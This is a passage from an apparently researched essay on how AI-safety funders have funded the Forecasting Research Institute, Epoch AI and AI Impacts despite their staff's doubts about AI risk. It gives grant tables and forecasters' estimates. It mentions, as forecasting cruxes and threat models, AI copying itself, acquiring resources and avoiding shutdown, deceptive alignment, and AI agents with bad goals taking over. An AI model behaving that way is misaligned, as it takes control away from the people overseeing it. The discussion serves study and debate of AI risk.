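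But FRI collects other people's estimates and is not itself an organisation of doubters. A funder may find those estimates useful whether they are high or low. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Tetlock is also a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. They have less to lose by offending a donor than a young researcher who lives on grants and personally argues that AI takeover is a fantasy.

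### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the worried

Some participants blamed the failure to persuade on the tournament's format, in which they argued about dozens of questions with near strangers in long comment threads. FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and a single subject. Open Philanthropy paid the $150,000 cost from its AI risk programme.

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The "concerned" participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent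 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both the sceptics and the concerned group forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason from outside the debate, which was that politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

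Ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. A person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

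P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose a worried expert puts the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25%, and sees a 20% chance that the answer to their crux question will be a reassuring "yes". A "yes" would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. A sceptic who starts at 1% might also see a 20% chance of a "yes", but find that answer alarming. A "yes" would then raise their estimate to 3.37%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.41%. At least half the people in each group had a question about as informative as these. They could imagine changing their minds, but usually not enough to reach the other side's estimate.

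One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests advanced AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, so a "yes" would alarm them. The worried would be reassured by a "no", because AI would have progressed for several more years without that danger appearing. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

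Most of the other strong cruxes mattered to just one group. The worried experts wanted to know how alignment research would go, while the sceptics wanted to know whether lethal technologies would be developed and whether AI systems would show signs of seeking power. Learning about AI's economic effects in the next few years would have changed few minds, though these effects are often debated. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their views by 2030. The researchers thought people would mainly take such a change as a sign of new evidence, but could not rule out conformity.

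The two groups were closer on some other questions than on the headline one. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the median concerned expert gave 88%. For extinction or other severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics mainly expected the danger to come later. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the concerned group. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one sceptic wrote.

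The definition of catastrophe also excluded much of what worries AI safety researchers, such as AI taking permanent control but leaving billions of people alive with a working economy. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the emphasis on extinction misleading. So the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not measure how much the two groups disagreed about losing control of AI.

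Open Philanthropy had some influence over the project, since its staff helped choose the people who would argue for the view closest to their own, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky commented on a draft. FRI still reported that the sceptics had barely changed their views. It added that the sceptics had spent more time on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails than the people the funder had recommended, and might be more conscientious. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

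### The end of the Forecasting Fund

A year after FRI's $10 million award, the programme that had recommended it began to close. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* had promised $8–10 million for AI tools that make forecasts or help people reason, and took applications until early February 2026. On 25 February the staff added that they were winding down the Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of these projects than planned. Coefficient Giving later wrote that the fund had been inactive since 30 March, but that other funds, such as its AI programme, Navigating Transformative AI, would still make "key forecasting grants". Neither notice gave a reason for the closure.

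The decision fits a long-running complaint that forecasting has achieved too little for the money spent on it. When Open Philanthropy first set up the programme, a commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program Forecasting* wrote that the forecasting websites it had supported seemed underwhelming for their cost. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 forum post, makes the complaint at length. The writer, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, estimated that effective altruists had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The writer knew of no case in which forecasts had led to demonstrably better decisions, comparable to animal campaigners getting hens out of cages or malaria charities saving lives, and argued that forecasting had survived because effective altruists enjoy it.

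The post appeared after the fund closed, so it cannot have caused the closure. The writer welcomed the decision but still expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026 or 2027. A commenter put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million.

Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied that forecasts had influenced important decisions, but that many of the details were confidential and FRI had shared them mainly with its funders. He compared the institute with think tanks, whose benefits are also hard to measure. The writer answered that it is difficult to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. Critics of AI safety funding make the same argument about researchers who depend on donors worried about AI, but the writer used it against an institute known for low estimates of AI risk.

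None of this suggests that Coefficient Giving closed the fund to get rid of doubters. The fund supported websites, software and general research on prediction, most of which had nothing to do with whether AI will kill everyone. Cutting off FRI also wouldn't reliably suppress low estimates, because its surveys produce high ones too. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe (again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity) by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. FRI's three-year award should last until early 2028, well after the fund's closure.

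The closure could still make things harder for doubters. A forecasting team can value a study for improving people's judgement, whatever it finds about AI, but an AI risk team has to compare it with projects meant to reduce the danger directly. Grantmakers who think the danger is obvious may see little value in another study of whether it exists. One reader of the forum exchange wrote that FRI's case was nearly empty without its AI applications, and that funders should therefore hold it to the higher standard they apply to AI safety projects. Rosenberg agreed that it made sense to compare FRI with other AI-related work.

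The grant record gives some reason to doubt that they will behave this way. The AI risk programme, not the forecasting team, paid for both the debate with the sceptics and the expert panel. EA Funds, which is closing the Long-Term Future Fund, also plans to fund forecasting through its new Transformative AI Fund, but that fund's main purpose is AI safety too.

### Forecasters' record on AI progress

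FRI's tournament gave doubters an argument from authority. If the people with the best forecasting records think extinction from AI is very unlikely, funders should perhaps defer to them. This argument has since weakened, because superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) examined 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, the first whose answers were known. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts 24.6%, so the results surprised the experts too, though less. Superforecasters gave a probability of 9.3% to the score that AI reached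 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and experts 21.4%. For its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages, superforecasters gave 20.1% and experts 43.5%.

The same habit of expecting slow change made superforecasters more accurate than the experts on clean hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, though both groups were too optimistic. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change.

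The AI results show how well people predicted the pace of progress, but they are only indirect evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. FRI found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so people who worry about AI cannot cite better short-term forecasts as proof of better judgement about extinction. Rosenberg wrote in 2026 that most forecasters were substantially underestimating AI's abilities, but that the evidence about their forecasts of risk was less clear.

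Faster progress should still raise some low estimates. In a follow-up question, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2%, but at about 1% if AGI or similarly transformative AI arrived by 2070. Someone who accepts those answers and now expects AGI well before 2070 should put the risk at about 1%, which is still only a third of the experts' original 3%.

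A grantmaker therefore has good reason to discount doubters who rely on AI developing slowly, since their predictions about AI progress, the part of their case that anyone can check, have been poor. The sceptics in FRI's 2023 debate mostly didn't rely on slow progress. They expected AI to outthink humans in nearly every field by 2100, but doubted that it would adopt goals that led to human extinction or find it easy to kill everyone. Superforecasters' mistakes about benchmarks are weak evidence about either doubt, so they don't give funders a good reason to turn down a researcher who wants to investigate those doubts.

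## Epoch AI: grants before and after its staff's doubts became public

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes other people's low estimates of AI risk. At Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, the director himself publicly rejected part of the case for AI doom in 2025, and three more sceptical colleagues left to found a company that aims to automate all work. Nearly all of Epoch's donations come from Coefficient Giving. Its grants to Epoch grew after April 2025, when they should have shrunk or stopped if the funder punished open doubt. There are several possible reasons for the growth, though.

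### What Epoch produces

Epoch, founded in 2022, collects data on the computing power, cost and abilities of AI systems, and its researchers write about what the trends could mean for the economy. In Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) described an estimate that the world could soon have up to nearly 2 billion AI agents, and trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. A month later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the newsletter that additions to the world's AI computing capacity were doubling every nine months. In a controlled test by Epoch, an AI model that anyone can download had also broken into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

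Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists the group's income and answers questions about it, describes the staff as split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and the organisation as "decidedly neutral". Epoch doesn't lobby or recommend policies. Its staff might estimate how many developers a rule based on computing power would affect, and point out that the threshold must rise to keep that number small, but they wouldn't say whether a government should adopt the rule.

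Epoch also accepts that some of its work may speed AI up. It worked with OpenAI to build FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and it has studied what might stop AI systems from growing. AI developers can use both the benchmark and the research. A donor whose main goal was to slow AI down therefore had reason to hesitate to fund Epoch long before anyone argued about its staff's opinions.

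### What Sevilla and his colleagues believed

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director and co-founder, wrote on X in January 2025 that slowing AI development was a mistake. In April he posted a longer statement. His median estimate for nearly full automation of society was 2045, and he expected very large benefits by 2030. He was "not very concerned about violent AI takeover", opposed export controls on AI chips, and on balance supported faster development so that people could benefit earlier.

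He still worried that a few people would gain too much power, and about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control of their economies and institutions bit by bit as AI replaces them. He also thought that nobody was likely to align AI robustly. He put the probability that AI would turn out net bad for humans at 15%. His p(doom) could be no higher than that, because the 15% covers existential catastrophe as well as far milder outcomes. That upper limit is well within the range of risk estimates held by Open Philanthropy's contest judges.

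Sevilla differed more from the funders in what he was willing to give up for safety. He wrote that he would refuse a hypothetical 100-year delay even if it cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would die before AI could help them. He would seriously consider the delay if it divided the risk by 100. Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live would accept even the first offer, because a 14-point reduction in the risk to the whole future would far outweigh the loss of a century. Sevilla added that he didn't think humanity faced this choice, and that it would not be his place to make it alone.

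People on effective altruist forums disagreed about how to classify Sevilla. One critic called his statement a plain rejection of concern about existential risk. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that Sevilla sincerely wanted to reduce the risk, among other aims, but disagreed with his critics about which dangers were likely and whether a pause would help. Sevilla fits two of the kinds of doubter described earlier, since he disbelieved in a violent takeover and was mildly accelerationist.

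Three of his colleagues, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, were more sceptical. They had said publicly for some time that the usual arguments for AI doom were weak and that delay would waste enormous benefits. One listener thought Barnett and Erdil were close to openly mocking the traditional case for AI risk by the last hour of their debate on an Epoch podcast.

Erdil doubted an AI takeover but still expected AI to become very capable. By November 2026 he saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 would produce AI more competent than any human expert, and his median date for full automation was 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) had expected a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most worried forecasters, but found that they agreed on a good deal. Although Kokotajlo put the same chance above 50%, both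 thought society needed a plan for either case. They still disagreed about how well future AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat them.

### The Mechanize departure

On 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced their new company, Mechanize. It would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to teach AI systems to do ordinary jobs, with the aim of "the full automation of the economy". The founders expected most of AI's value to come from automating everyday work rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Epoch's newsletter had published much the same argument while they worked there.

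The announcement drew fierce criticism. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*, quoted Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, telling Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." Another X user took the announcement as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had directly contributed to work on the most advanced AI. Barnett had already left Epoch, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for about another month, which made it harder to separate the two organisations. Epoch had also reposted the announcement and wished the founders well, which some readers saw as tacit approval. A TechCrunch report, *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), quoted an Epoch director who joked about getting "a comms crisis" for a birthday.

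Much of the anger was about what the three founders were doing. One commenter wanted the community to stay open to criticism of its main assumptions, but also to condemn people who are overconfident in unusual views and act on them in ways that probably do damage. On this view, a doubter may write that AI is safe but should not build a company on that belief. Several others defended the founders, saying they had broken no promise and suspecting that critics really objected to the side they had taken.

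Sevilla drew criticism as well, though he was staying at Epoch and had only stated his opinions. Some readers objected to his wish for his family to benefit from AI, which he had called "selfish", because effective altruists are supposed to weigh everyone's interests equally. Another replied that nobody would have complained about him loving his family if he had been more worried about AI. That reply is persuasive because people who campaign for a pause often mention their children's future without rebuke. This difference suggests that peers scrutinize a doubter's motives more closely.

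One of Sevilla's critics felt bad about singling him out, because he and Epoch had opened themselves to attack by being unusually frank. The critic guessed that for every organisation as open as Epoch, at least three others were only pretending to care about existential risk. No data support this guess, but if it is roughly right, staff at those organisations would have learned from the episode that candour invites attack, whatever funders thought of it.

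### Whether donors had been misled

More seriously, critics charged that Epoch's staff had used money meant for AI safety to prepare for work with the opposite aim. Oliver Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Others noted that Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers could easily assume it shared their goals.

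Barnett answered that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing AI and used it to speed AI up. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, and its founders did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from their earlier jobs. He also rejected the idea that working for a charity binds a person to its donors' views forever, arguing that nothing in ordinary morality or law forbids people from changing jobs or changing their minds. He added that any such duty would not apply to him because, as far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary did not mention slowing AI.

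Open Philanthropy's published descriptions mostly support him on the last point. It described its $6.9 million grant of April 2023 as support for a group studying trends in machine learning to understand the pace of AI progress and forecast its economic effects. The description doesn't mention slowing anything. But Open Philanthropy filed the grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so a critic could fairly expect the work to make AI less dangerous. The public description is also only a summary, and the grant agreement may have included more.

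One of Barnett's critics then withdrew the claim that the funders had wanted to slow AI, and wrote instead that they had wanted to understand AI's abilities to make it safer. The critic still suspected that what Barnett had learned from work they paid for had helped him see a business opportunity. Another critic thought his denial left a lot open because it included the word "meaningfully". Barnett replied that people were treating an accusation as credible without evidence, even though he had denied it.

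A third commenter thought the duty might be real but temporary. Suppose a young lawyer spends several years at an environmental charity, gains skill and a reputation, and then takes a lucrative job with a timber company. The lawyer breaks no contract, but former colleagues have some reason to feel betrayed. Governments often restrict what officials may do for a period after they leave, partly to avoid the appearance of impropriety. The commenter probably still wouldn't have faulted Barnett, but didn't want people to conclude that former grantees owe their funders nothing.

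In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025. One reader also asked whether donors would have funded it for so long if they had known that opinions there would shift. The reader argued that a progressive campaign group that moves to the political centre should stop spending progressives' donations and might have to offer to return them. The reader conceded that Epoch had shifted less than that, and that its donors had arguably received the data and forecasts they paid for.

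Sevilla's account makes a refund harder to justify. He wrote that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had become more sceptical as he learned more. He also said he had tried to be open about this, but changed his mind often and could not announce every change. A donor who pays researchers to investigate an open question has to accept that they may end up disagreeing with the donor. If Epoch had promised that its staff's conclusions would not change, its research would have been worth much less.

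Even so, the episode may have made things harder for researchers who express doubts in future. One critic argued that forecasting groups need staff with varied opinions to correct each other's biases, but that people worried about AI will share less with colleagues who might leave to profit from speeding it up. Funders who want varied opinions now have to consider that risk. Some readers concluded that safety groups should hire people who share their values.

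### The grants in order of date

Epoch publishes its donations of $70,000 or more. These are the ones it lists from Coefficient Giving.

| Date on Epoch's list | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support (two years) |
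| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

The funder's and donor's own records confirm several of these entries. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* (2022) confirms the first grant. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) dates the two-year, $4.1 million award to February 2025 instead of April 2024, but both dates are before the Mechanize announcement.

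Epoch dates the $8.5 million grant only to April 2025, so Open Philanthropy may have approved it shortly before or shortly after the founders announced Mechanize on the 17th. Open Philanthropy's staff had almost certainly begun considering the grant before the announcement, since even the unusually quick approval of Tsimerman's institute in 2026 took twelve days. The grant therefore isn't evidence of how the funder reacted to the dispute, and a cautious test should count it among the earlier grants.

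The grant still has some value as evidence. By April 2025, Sevilla had called slowing AI a mistake, and Barnett and Erdil had expressed their doubts on a podcast. Anyone at Open Philanthropy who followed Epoch's work could therefore have known that several of its leading researchers rejected much of the case for AI doom. Open Philanthropy then made its largest grant to Epoch up to that point.

By a cautious count, Epoch received about $21.8 million from Coefficient Giving up to and including April 2025, and about $26.1 million in 2026. A funder that wanted to punish Epoch could have let its support run out, and the last two grants for general support were in fact eighteen months apart, compared with ten to twelve months between earlier ones by Epoch's dates. But the grant before the long gap, $8.5 million, was bigger than any earlier one and could reasonably last longer, and Coefficient Giving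 paid for the data-centre tracker in the meantime.

The October 2026 grant looks less extraordinary given how much the funder's budget grew. Epoch's grants were equivalent to about 2.4% of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 and, at most, about 2.6% of the $1 billion or more it expected to commit in 2026. Epoch's funding therefore grew roughly in line with the funder's budget, as one would expect if the funder neither punished nor rewarded Epoch for its staff's opinions. The comparison is rough because the October grant may cover several years and the budget figures may leave out some of the funder's AI spending.

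There is less evidence about Epoch's other main donor, Jaan Tallinn, who gave it $600,000 in January 2025, before the dispute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists no grant to Epoch. It recommends $750,000 for the forecasting site Metaculus, $548,000 for METR and about $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. The evaluators included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and they might well have been unsympathetic to Epoch. But Epoch may not have applied, since it had just received money from both Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

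Epoch then lists $195,000 from SFF in May 2026 and $451,000 in October 2026. According to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, SFF expected to publish its main-round recommendations in September, so the October grant probably came from that round. Together, the two grants slightly exceed Tallinn's gift of January 2025. Any objection SFF may have had to Epoch in 2025 didn't stop it from funding Epoch in 2026.

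### Why a worried funder would still pay

The most likely explanation is that Coefficient Giving wants Epoch's data and doesn't much mind what its staff think about takeover. A grantmaker who expects powerful AI soon needs to know how fast computing power is growing and what the newest models can do. Sevilla opposed export controls, but officials who want to enforce them can still use Epoch's figures on smuggled chips. In April 2025, he noted that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two well-known warnings about rapid AI progress, relied heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagreed with both. Three months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, had given Epoch $200,000 for a new benchmark.

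The purposes of the grants only partly fit this explanation. The money for the data-centre tracker bought data, and the computing budget probably did too. But about 87% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 money for Epoch was general support, which Epoch may spend as it chooses, including on salaries for sceptics and essays the funder dislikes. In 2023 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also gave Epoch a small grant, likewise filed under risks from advanced AI, specifically for "worldview investigations" into larger questions about AI. So Coefficient Giving was willing to support an organisation with prominent doubters as well as buy its data.

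However, Epoch's results have seldom been unwelcome to Open Philanthropy, because they mostly show AI growing quickly, which agrees with the funder's view that there is little time. Open Philanthropy renewed its funding of the Forecasting Research Institute after the institute reported unwelcome findings, whereas Epoch's staff had unwelcome opinions but produced findings that a worried grantmaker could use. A sceptic whose research consisted mainly of arguments that AI takeover is implausible would be much less useful to the funder.

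The departures also complicate the comparison, because the three most outspoken doubters had left by the time Coefficient Giving made its 2026 grants. The funder no longer had to consider whether it was paying people who wanted to automate the economy as fast as possible. There is no sign that it made their departure a condition of its support. But the 2026 grants are better evidence of how it treated an organisation led by someone with Sevilla's mixed views than of whether it would have renewed funding for a group led by Barnett.

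The grants also don't show whether doubters have to be better than other applicants. Few groups collect as much data on AI as Epoch, and many people on every side of the debate use that data. A funder might overlook opinions at such an organisation that would count against an unknown researcher with one promising idea.

### Income from companies and governments

Epoch depends unusually heavily on Coefficient Giving, which provided about 96% of the money in the listed donations with a stated amount. The rest includes the gifts from Tallinn, SFF and Aschenbrenner, $400,000 from Likith Govindaiah, $165,000 from Sentinel Bio for tracking biological AI models, and $100,000 each from Carl Shulman and Girish Sastry. Schmidt Sciences also paid for a pilot project, but Epoch doesn't give the amount. Epoch's director voiced doubts publicly despite this dependence, which suggests that fear of losing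 a dominant funder doesn't reliably silence people, although a founder with a strong reputation can take risks that a junior employee may not.

Epoch also earns money from contracts. OpenAI paid it to develop FrontierMath. It has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and run a small pilot for Anthropic. Other clients include the EU AI Office, the British government's technology department and the investment firm Bridgewater. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It puts any profit into its research.

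Before accepting a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. It wants its staff to be free to say what they believe, whoever paid for the work. It prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions, such as when it advises governments on sensitive subjects. Epoch now promises to disclose industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to its data, which addresses earlier complaints about the FrontierMath benchmark. Many people learned only in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and critics alleged that OpenAI had access to it.

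These clients give Epoch incentives that conflict with those from its safety donors. An AI company would rather not pay a group that calls its products a threat to humanity. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which would lose value if governments halted AI development. Its staff's support for faster progress could therefore reflect its customers' influence as easily as independence from its donors. Epoch doesn't publish what its contracts pay, so outsiders can't tell whether it could survive if Coefficient Giving withdrew its funding.

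## AI Impacts: a decade of small grants

AI Impacts has studied the future of AI for longer than Epoch, but with far less money. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for it from 2016 to 2023. Epoch has received nearly $48 million from the same funder since 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute about $18 million. AI Impacts also published some well-known criticisms of the case for AI doom, but these are unlikely to explain its smaller funding, given its co-founder's estimate of the risk and the dates of its grants.

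### What AI Impacts publishes

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum's page about the group. At first it was little more than one part-time job. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, which together would pay a part-time researcher until September 2016. AI Impacts sets out the reasons behind people's views about AI, looks for where they disagree, and updates its pages as evidence comes in.

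AI Impacts' sceptical reputation rests partly on a long investigation of whether technologies advance in sudden jumps. Its researchers searched historical trends, such as the greatest altitude people had reached, for times when progress jumped far ahead of its earlier pace. Some accounts of AI catastrophe depend on such a jump, because gradual progress would give people more time to notice a dangerous system and correct it.

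The reputation also comes from Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published in 2022. The basic case for existential risk ("x-risk") is that superintelligent AIs will pursue goals, that those goals will probably lead to outcomes we would regard as extremely bad, and that building such AIs would therefore probably ruin the future. Grace listed weak points in each step. In 2023 her colleague Jeffrey Heninger argued that AI systems still relied too heavily on human-run infrastructure to cause human extinction easily without endangering themselves.

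The group's most widely cited work, however, has helped people who worry about AI. Grace ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts reported in an October 2025 post that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from advanced AI. Funders worried about AI had no reason to dislike that result. AI Impacts (2023) noted in a newsletter that one article citing the survey had called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety.

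### Grace's own estimate

In *Will AI end everything?* (2023), a talk at an effective altruism conference, Grace put the overall probability of doom at 19%, without saying by when. By doom she mainly meant that AI takes control of the long-term future and humans lose the chance to achieve the good things they hope for, whether or not it kills everyone. She told the audience that a stranger had urged her to work on AI risk on her first day in America, in 2008, and that she wasn't convinced but had been thinking about it ever since.

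Most of the 19% came from one scenario, in which AI agents with bad goals take over. Grace treated thinking as a resource, and asked how much of the thinking done by future AIs would serve bad ends. She guessed that 28% of it would belong to agents, meaning systems that pursue goals of their own, and the rest to tools. Agents would be free to spend half their thinking on their own goals, would gain control of 20% of the tools' thinking, and would have bad goals half the time:

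0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.14

So about 14% of AI thinking would go to bad goals. But this is an average over many possible futures, and the danger lies in those where bad goals get more thinking than good ones. When Grace allowed each guess to vary, that happened in 27% of cases. She lowered the figure to about 18%, because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way and humans might still own the money AIs earned. Other scenarios brought the total to 19%. She stressed that she had made the numbers up and might change her mind the next day.

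Grace rejected some popular arguments for AI risk. One was that an AI's values will probably be bad because there are so many possible values. She called this "a pretty bad argument", since there are also countless ways to arrange metal and people still build cars. She also doubted that a small error in an AI's values would spoil everything, because AI can already produce a human face more accurately than she could draw one. But she thought deceptive alignment, the subject of Wheaton's contest essay, was an important argument that she didn't understand very well. She suspected that most people who collected arguments about AI risk had wanted to explain the danger more than to check whether it existed, and that she was biased the other way.

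Grace's 19% is above the 15% that Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave for AI turning out net bad for humans, and well within the range held by the judges of Open Philanthropy's contest. She also wants AI development to slow down, which Sevilla called a mistake. In a May 2024 post on the AI Impacts blog, she wrote that it seemed worth trying to slow AI "to steer successfully around the shoals of extinction". She is therefore not a doubter in the sense used here, but her case shows how funders treat someone who accepts the danger and publicly criticizes the arguments for it.

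### The grants from 2016 to 2023

These are the main grants to AI Impacts after the two that Grace announced in 2015.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | General support (two years) |
| November 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 | General support |
| By July 2022 | SFF (several grants) | More than $450,000 | Mostly general support |
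| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 | General support |
| Second half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $546,000 | General support |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $620,000 | General support (two years) |
| July 2023 | Probably SFF | $341,000 | General support |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $162,000 | General support |
| 2023 or early 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $345,000 | Survey of AI researchers |

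Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* (2016) records the $32,000, which was meant for "strategic questions" about the risks of advanced AI. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, reproduces the description of the $100,000 renewal. It also lists the July 2023 grant without naming the donor, which was probably SFF because it had supported AI Impacts repeatedly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Impacts* (2023) records the $162,000. Including $75,000 from EA Funds and the money from 2015, AI Impacts received roughly $3.1 million in total.

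The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received Open Philanthropy's 2018 and 2020 grants on AI Impacts' behalf. Open Philanthropy described the 2020 grant as money for AI Impacts' own work. MIRI is one of the most pessimistic groups in the field, but it handled money for a project that looked for flaws in the case for doom, and it still collects donations for AI Impacts.

The survey was harder to pay for than grant databases suggest. Longterm Wiki and the EA Forum's page both list a $250,000 Future Fund award to AI Impacts for repeating it, but Stewart and Grace (2022) wrote in a year-end update that the money never arrived because FTX collapsed. Paying participants in the 2022 survey had cost about $30,000, and Stewart and Grace invited another donor to cover that cost and take "the funders' share of moral credit".

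Open Philanthropy later recommended $345,000 for an expert survey on AI progress. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023, up from 738 in 2022. The number rose partly because AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two.

Open Philanthropy recommended about $547,000 for AI Impacts before Grace published her counterarguments and $965,000 afterwards, almost two-thirds of the total. Any offence the essay caused did not stop the funder from later making its largest grant to the group.

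The general support was less generous than it looks, though. *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022) lists no period for the $364,893, but Stewart and Grace said it had supported the group for three months. The $620,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2023 had to last two years, or $310,000 a year. AI Impacts' figures imply that it wanted to spend $1.06 million to $1.56 million in 2023, so the new grant would cover a fifth to three-tenths of its costs each year at that level. Open Philanthropy's short description of the grant doesn't explain its size.

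### Growth, appeals for money and the slowdown

AI Impacts grew from two full-time staff to seven in 2022, after more than 250 people applied for its jobs. Six interns worked there that summer. By late December it had about $662,000, enough for five to eight months. Stewart and Grace asked for another $395,000 to $895,000 to cover 2023. In mid-2023 the group was still looking for money for that year and the next.

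AI Impacts seems to have got roughly what it needed for 2023, though perhaps late. The grants from the Future of Life Institute and probably SFF, plus half of Open Philanthropy's two-year award, come to $813,000. That is towards the upper end of what the appeal asked for, excluding the survey money.

The two-year award would have run out in about 2025, and no later grant to AI Impacts from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving has come to light. The group became much less active in public. Its blog published at least eleven posts between May and December 2024, one in 2025 and none in the first months of 2026. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) asked for recent surveys, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". They were still "coming soon" that October, and AI Impacts had not announced them on its blog by May 2026.

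In June 2026 the donation page of AI Impacts still said the group was "not fully funded through 2023". It said new work on AI Impacts was being done at MIRI, and gave no current budget or number of staff. On her personal website, Katja Grace calls AI Impacts "a long-running project", so it has not formally closed. Neither AI Impacts nor its funders have publicly explained the slowdown. A funder refusing to renew a grant could have caused it, but so could staff leaving for other jobs or a decision to move the work into MIRI.

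### Why AI Impacts received so much less

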